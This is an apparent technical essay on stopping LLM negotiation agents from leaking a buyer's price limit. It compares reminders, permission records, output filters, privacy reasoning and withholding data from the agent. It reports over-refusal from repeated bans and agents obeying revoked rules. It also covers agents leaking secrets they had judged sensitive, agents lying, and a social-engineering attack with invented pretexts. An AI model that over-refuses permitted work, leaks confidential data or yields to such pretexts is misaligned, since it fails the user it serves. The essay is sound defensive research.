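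The agent may also reveal that a rule exists. In trial runs for BayesBench, simulated users sometimes repeated their control text in the conversation, and Xiang's small model talked about its instruction more often when an intervention increased its attention to the prompt. Zhu and Yuan's reminder ends with a request for the model to acknowledge it. In a live negotiation, an obedient agent might send that acknowledgement to the supplier: "Understood, I will not disclose our maximum price." The supplier would then know that there is a fixed limit worth asking about, even though the message contains no figure. Leins and colleagues avoided part of the problem by keeping reminders out of the shared transcript. Instructing the agent not to mention the reminder would help with the rest.

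Frequent reminders could also make an agent refuse too much. Three of the models Li and Shi tested already failed mainly in this way, and repeating a bare ban before every message would encourage it. Read literally, "Never reveal the maximum price" forbids the agent from giving the figure even to the buyer's own finance department. An agent repeatedly reminded of what it must not say may also become vague about delivery dates and quantities, which the supplier needs.

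The best-measured side effect of reminders is that an outdated one can keep an agent following a rule that has been revoked or changed. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models in five scenarios where users revoked or changed a rule during the conversation. Without reminders, the models wrongly followed the old rule in one of 35 cases. When the software kept inserting the old rule, they followed it in 26 cases. When it inserted the updated rule instead, they never followed the old one. If the buyer decides at turn 30 to tell the supplier its limit in exchange for a faster delivery, but the reminder still forbids this, the agent will probably keep refusing until someone changes the reminder.

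## Recording who may know what, and enforcing it outside the conversation

A reminder stops being useful if the rule it repeats is out of date or leaves something out. The buyer may change the rule, or tell the agent a second secret at turn 12, and something has to keep track of what now applies. The agent's software can do this with explicit state, which is a structured record, kept apart from the running dialogue, of what is confidential, who may know it and what the agent has already disclosed. Late in the negotiation, the buyer's record might look like this:

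| Item | Who may know | Purpose | Permission ends | Already disclosed to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum price: 140 dollars | Finance department | Judging offers | When the talks end | Turn 10: "a little above 130" |
| Stock runs out in March | Finance department | Planning delivery | When the talks end | Nothing |
| Order quantity: 2,000 parts | Finance department, supplier | Getting a quote | When the talks end | Turn 4: the exact number |

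Once a permission's end date has passed, the agent should share the item with no one, because the supplier could still use the buyer's limit in next year's talks. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a similar contract to each disclosure. The contract specifies the purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime, and whether the recipient may forward the information or store it in memory.

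The weakest way to use the record is to show it to the model before every message. A stronger way is to have a separate checker compare each draft with the record. The strongest is to use the record to decide what the agent is told, so that the agent talking to the supplier never receives the price. To compare the three, suppose that at turn 31 the supplier's agent writes, "You said you could go a little above 130. So is your limit about 135?"

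### A record the model reads

If the software does nothing more than show the model the record, the model can read that the supplier isn't allowed to know the maximum price and that an earlier message hinted at it. The model might then write, "I can't comment on our limit. What's your best price for 2,000 parts?" But it could also write, "No, we can go to 140," and the software wouldn't block the message.

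The record's main advantage over a reminder is its list of past disclosures. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which is about training agents to protect their users' interests, instructs an agent not to "reveal, confirm, narrow, or imply" private information that the other side could exploit. An agent can avoid narrowing a range only if it knows the range the other side already has.

No published experiment seems to have tested such a record on secrets in long conversations. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), revised in October 2026 as *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, tested a simpler record that holds only standing instructions. In its system, REA, a small model checks whether each user message is an instruction for all later replies, such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words". If so, the software stores it separately and puts it at the start of every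 later context. The software scores each earlier exchange by its similarity to the user's latest message, then includes it in full, includes it with a compressed reply, or leaves it out.

The table shows how well a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model followed standing instructions under different arrangements. The scale appears to run to 10.

| What the model reads | Adherence |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.76 |
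| The conversation with compressed replies | 7.37 |
| Only exchanges similar to the latest message | 1.95 |
| Similar exchanges and stored instructions (REA) | 8.18 |
| Stored instructions and all its earlier replies | 6.63 |
| Stored instructions and none of its earlier replies | 7.89 |

The similarity filter explains the score of 1.95. It drops an instruction to start every reply with the letter O because that instruction has nothing in common with a question about sport. Storing instructions separately therefore mostly undoes a loss caused by the filter itself, much as restoring a lost policy undid a loss caused by compaction. It would help the buyer's agent more with a rule the buyer adds at turn 12 than with one in the system prompt, which is always in the context.

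The last two rows suggest that the model's own replies matter at least as much. Storing the instructions while keeping every reply raised the score by 0.87 points over the plain conversation. Removing all the model's earlier replies as well raised it by a further 1.26 points. This fits the evidence that models imitate their own lapses.

The 2025 version describes adherence as near-perfect, staying above 8.1 as conversations went on while ordinary systems declined quickly. The revised version says only that REA sustains adherence. This test comes from a benchmark with conversations of 5 to 12 turns, so it can't show what happens at turn 50. A separate test with more than 60 turns measured answer quality, which rose from 6.32 to 7.36, but not adherence to instructions. The two versions report identical scores even though the revision lowers the similarity needed to include an exchange in full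 from 0.8 to 0.7, so some of the figures may predate that change.

### Recognising a secret without withholding it

A record in the context helps only if the model uses it while writing. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often leak information they can identify as sensitive. Under a prompt that stressed discretion, a model classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but leaked it in 33.1% of cases when carrying out a task such as writing an email. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about completing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

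PrivacyChecker makes the model judge what it may share as part of the task. Before writing, the model lists every piece of information it might share and describes each in the terms of contextual integrity, such as who would receive it. It then decides whether each may be shared and gives a reason. Over 493 tasks, the leak rate fell from 33.06% to 8.32% for GPT-4o and from 36.08% to 7.30% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models' helpfulness scores fell by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

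GPT-4o's leak rate fell further, to 4.26%, when the researchers replaced its own list with a correct one. This is good evidence for writing the record in advance. The model also has to write its judgements down. When Qwen3-14B without reasoning made them silently, its leak rate nearly doubled, from 15.91% to 30.63%.

DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases with PrivacyChecker. In 18 of them, it found the private item but classified it as fine to share, and in 3 it missed the item. A record that names the secret and its permitted recipients should prevent most of these 21 leaks. In another 11, the model correctly classified the item as one to withhold, then included it anyway. The other 4 were mostly scoring problems. A better record wouldn't prevent the 11 leaks that followed a correct classification, so something other than the model writing the message has to block them.

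Wang and colleagues tried this too, by turning PrivacyChecker into a separate tool that has to approve each email before the agent sends it. With OpenAI's o3 on about 150 tasks, the leak rate was 26.3% without any check, 8.0% with the check in the system prompt and 5.3% with the separate tool. When the email came from another agent, the rate was 6.7% with the system prompt and 8.7% with the tool. The gaps between the prompt and the tool are only three or four tasks each, so they don't show that moving the check outside the agent helps. The tool probably showed no clear advantage because a model was still judging each case from scratch, with no record to compare the draft against.

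### A checker between the agent and the supplier

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* tests RECONS, a filter that sits between agents and uses a record of permissions. It handles each message in three steps. Suppose the buyer's agent has drafted "No, we can go to 140."

1. **Detect.** The filter looks for sensitive values, first with patterns for things like account numbers, then with a small model that recognises names and similar items, and finally with a language model that reads for meaning. Here it should flag the maximum price.
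2. **Decide.** It looks up whether this recipient may have this item. If so, the message goes out unchanged. The supplier is not on the list for the maximum price.
3. **Transform.** It changes the message according to the kind of value. It encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, swaps a name for a pseudonym, rewrites sensitive prose, and deletes whatever it cannot safely change.

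The supplier might then receive "I can't comment on our limit." The software should also replace the draft with this version in the agent's history, or the agent may later repeat the leak.

The filter needs to rewrite or delete the text containing a price, rather than substitute a different number. If it changed 140 to 873, the agent would be lying to the supplier, who might act on the number. Agents can also lie without a filter, which may be why *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) includes an audit of whether a shopping agent describes personal circumstances that its customer doesn't have.

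The researchers tuned RECONS on 80 scenarios and tested it on 405 others:

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | |
| Presidio, an open tool for finding personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS, ignoring who the recipient is | 29.81% | 100% |

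(The paper puts the missing figure at 0%, which must be a mistake or a placeholder, since without a filter nothing removes the authorised disclosures.)

RECONS stopped nearly as much as blanket redaction and kept far more of what agents were allowed to share, but the figures in the second column come from only 303 disclosures, in 10 of the 405 scenarios. Checking the recipient also seems to have added little, since a fixed list of shareable items (last row) let through only half a percentage point more than RECONS and kept every authorised disclosure. The advantage over blanket redaction seems to come mainly from having a list of permissions at all.

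The filter missed nearly 30%, which is a lot. In 95.5% of the remaining disclosures, it had never detected the value, so the later steps could not act on it. Of the values it did detect, only about 2% got through. The checker for the buyer's agent has an easier task because it can read the price in the record instead of working out what might be sensitive.

Even so, the checker can't just block every message that contains "140". If the supplier offers 140 dollars, the agent must be able to write "We accept your offer of 140." Blocking 140 while allowing 139 and 141 could also reveal the limit, because the supplier could notice which number was missing.

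The checker needs the list of past disclosures too. A draft such as "No, a bit more than that" contains no figure, but together with the earlier hint it leaves the supplier with very few prices. An extended version of the system by Xu and colleagues deals with this by keeping a running total. It estimates how much each disclosure adds to the risk, given everything the recipient has already seen, and blocks any message that would break the limit

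$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \Delta R_j \le B$$

where $\Delta R_j$ is the risk added by disclosure $j$ and $B$ is the total allowed. Suppose the buyer measures risk in bits and allows three. If "a little above 130" cut the possible prices from 64 to 8, that remark used up the whole allowance, and the checker should block every later hint. The arithmetic is simple, but someone still has to estimate what a vague sentence reveals. Xu and colleagues leave that to hand-written rules or a trained model.

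### Sorting the information before the agent writes

A system can also separate private from public information before it starts writing. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) split the task of summarising a meeting between several models. The participants had discussed a secret about a colleague who joined later and would read the summary. One model listed what happened in the meeting, another labelled each event private or public, and a third wrote the summary. In a two-model version, the first model both listed and labelled the events. The researchers varied whether the summarising model received the private events with a label or only the public ones, and whether it could also read the transcript.

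| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 70B: leaks / omits public facts | GPT-4o: leaks / omits public facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 29.5% / 23.5% | 23.0% / 12.0% |
| One model, reasoning step by step | 3.0% / 27.5% | 2.0% / 32.5% |
| Three models, private events labelled | 24.0% / 23.5% | 5.0% / 20.0% |
| Three models, public events only | 3.0% / 19.5% | 15.0% / 9.0% |
| Two models, public events only, no transcript | 0.5% / 47.0% | 12.0% / 13.0% |

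Llama leaked much less when it received only the public events, apparently because it tended to ignore the labels. GPT-4o leaked less with the labels, although its margins of error are several points wide. If the labelling model wrongly marks the secret as public, a writer that receives only the events marked public has no warning that anything is sensitive. This probably explains why GPT-4o leaked in 12% of cases even without the transcript, since the secret could reach it only through the list.

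Step-by-step reasoning in a single model produced some of the lowest leak rates in the table, but also left out more public facts. These tasks were short, with one output each. In a long conversation, a buyer would have to pay for the reasoning at every turn, and privacy would still depend on a model that can correctly judge what to share and then act against that judgment.

### An agent that doesn't know the price

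*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of keeping private data away from the agent that talks to the other party. Before the conversation starts, one model reads the user's task and personal data and selects the data the task requires. A second model receives only this selection and holds the conversation. The first model receives nothing the other party writes. If the other party, such as a doctor's office, later asks for relevant information that the second model lacks, the second model refers the request to the user, who decides.

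With ordinary questions, an agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of private facts when it had all the data and 97.2% when it had only the selection. The share of appropriate questions it answered correctly fell from 98.9% to 88.7%. On a harder set of facts and tasks, giving the agent only the selection improved privacy more, from 78.5% to 92.8%, and reduced usefulness less, from 83.5% to 77.2%. The paper's best-known result comes from a test with an attacker who invented reasons to share, such as an alien invasion. The agent with all the data protected only 45.2% of private facts, compared with 96.7% for the agent with the selection.

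Each of these tests was a single question and answer, so they don't test what should be the design's greatest strength in a long negotiation. If the price isn't in the agent's context, the agent can't state it at turn 1 or turn 50, no matter how diluted the rule is, how friendly the supplier has been or what the agent has said before.

*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to screen contents, using a program on the user's own device to keep, generalise or remove each element before a remote model sees it. *Indistinguishable Agents* uses a simpler version for comparison, in which the agent's own model rewrites its input and then works from the rewritten text.

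None of this directly solves the buyer's problem. The agent needs the price limit to judge an offer, so a program that selects what the task needs would have to hand it over. For cases where no message is safe, Xu and colleagues suggest that a trusted program do the private calculation and return only an authorised result. Here, that program would hold the buyer's limit, and the agent could ask it only whether a given offer is acceptable. When the supplier's agent asks whether the limit is about 135, the buyer's agent can truthfully write, "I don't know our limit. Send me a firm offer and I'll tell you if we accept." It would give the same reply to any other guess, so the reply reveals nothing about the limit.

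### How yes-or-no answers reveal the price

The answers about offers do reveal something. An offer is acceptable if it is no higher than the limit, so each answer rules out some prices. If the agent passes every answer on, a supplier who starts with 64 possible limits and always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs only six:

| Price asked about | Acceptable? | Limits still possible |
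|---|---|---|
| 133 | Yes | 133–164 (32 prices) |
| 149 | No | 133–148 (16) |
| 141 | No | 133–140 (8) |
| 137 | Yes | 137–140 (4) |
| 139 | Yes | 139–140 (2) |
| 140 | Yes | 140 (1) |

A cooperative supplier wouldn't do this deliberately, but ordinary haggling can have the same effect. If the agent turns down 141 and then says 140 would work, those two answers are enough to reveal its limit. Limiting the number of questions therefore lowers the average amount revealed but doesn't guarantee privacy in a particular negotiation.

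In real bargaining, a yes usually means a deal, so the supplier can't go on to test a higher price. But a hypothetical question such as "Would 133 work for you?" lets the supplier test a price without committing to it. The program should therefore respond only to firm offers, and the agent should pass on a yes only by accepting. The software must also stop the agent from asking the program about prices that the supplier hasn't offered. Otherwise, an agent preparing a counter-offer might ask the six questions itself, and it could then leak the limit because the answer would be in its context.

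Rounding gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose the program rounds every offer up to a multiple of five before comparing it with the limit. At least four limits always remain possible, however many questions the supplier asks. If the true limit is 140, the supplier can only learn that it lies between 140 and 144. Rounding does occasionally lose a deal. A buyer whose limit was 144 would turn down an offer of 141, because the program would round it up to 145.

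### Where the designs fail

**Incomplete records.** When an item is missing from the record, a model that reads the record and a checker that enforces it will probably both treat the item as free to share. REA's recogniser found 89% of the 38 standing instructions in a test set, missing about 4. Recording too much is much safer than recording too little. When Hong and colleagues removed all the stored instructions, adherence fell to about 2, while adding an irrelevant message to the store lowered it only to about 7.7.

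Withholding reverses the default, since the agent learns only what the program selects. The program can still select too much if it has a poor description of the purpose. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave only the general area of a task, such as health, instead of the specific task, the average share of private facts protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. "Negotiate with the supplier" would likewise be too general for the purpose column.

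**Paraphrase.** RECONS let through 55.7% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, compared with 23.3% of values with a fixed format, such as account numbers. Some messages imply a secret without describing it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) gives the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a hospital name that implies cancer but that standard tools for finding personal data would not flag.

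An agent that doesn't know the price limit can't paraphrase it, but it may be able to work it out. Some agents in the AirGapAgent tests could guess a withheld name from an email address. If the buyer's agent knows last year's price and the largest rise the company accepts, it can calculate the limit. The buyer has to withhold one of those facts as well.

**Stale permissions.** REA never removes anything from its store, so when a user revokes a rule, the old one stays in every later context alongside its replacement. Zhu and Yuan's models usually obeyed an outdated rule when the software kept inserting it. Xu and colleagues' system rechecks the recipient, purpose and lifetime each time an agent reads a stored disclosure, and no agent can widen the permission when passing the information on. In their tests, this blocked forwarding, logging and late retrieval that a filter on the wording alone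 allowed. However, the protection covers only the buyer's software, so an expiry date can't remove the price from the supplier's records once the supplier has it.

An outdated record can cause a bad deal instead of a leak if the agent doesn't know the buyer's price limit. If the buyer lowers the limit to 130 and nobody updates the program, the program will approve an offer of 138, and the agent can't notice the mistake.

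Both protections can make the agent less useful. A checker that blocks too much leaves the supplier with vague or delayed replies, but the buyer can see this happening and adjust the checker. Withholding the buyer's price limit from the agent is harder to make up for, because the agent then can't tell whether it is close to a deal or whether delivery in February is worth paying three dollars more. The program could judge whole packages of price, delivery date and warranty, but it would need to know what each of these is worth to the buyer, and its answers would gradually reveal those values as well as the limit.
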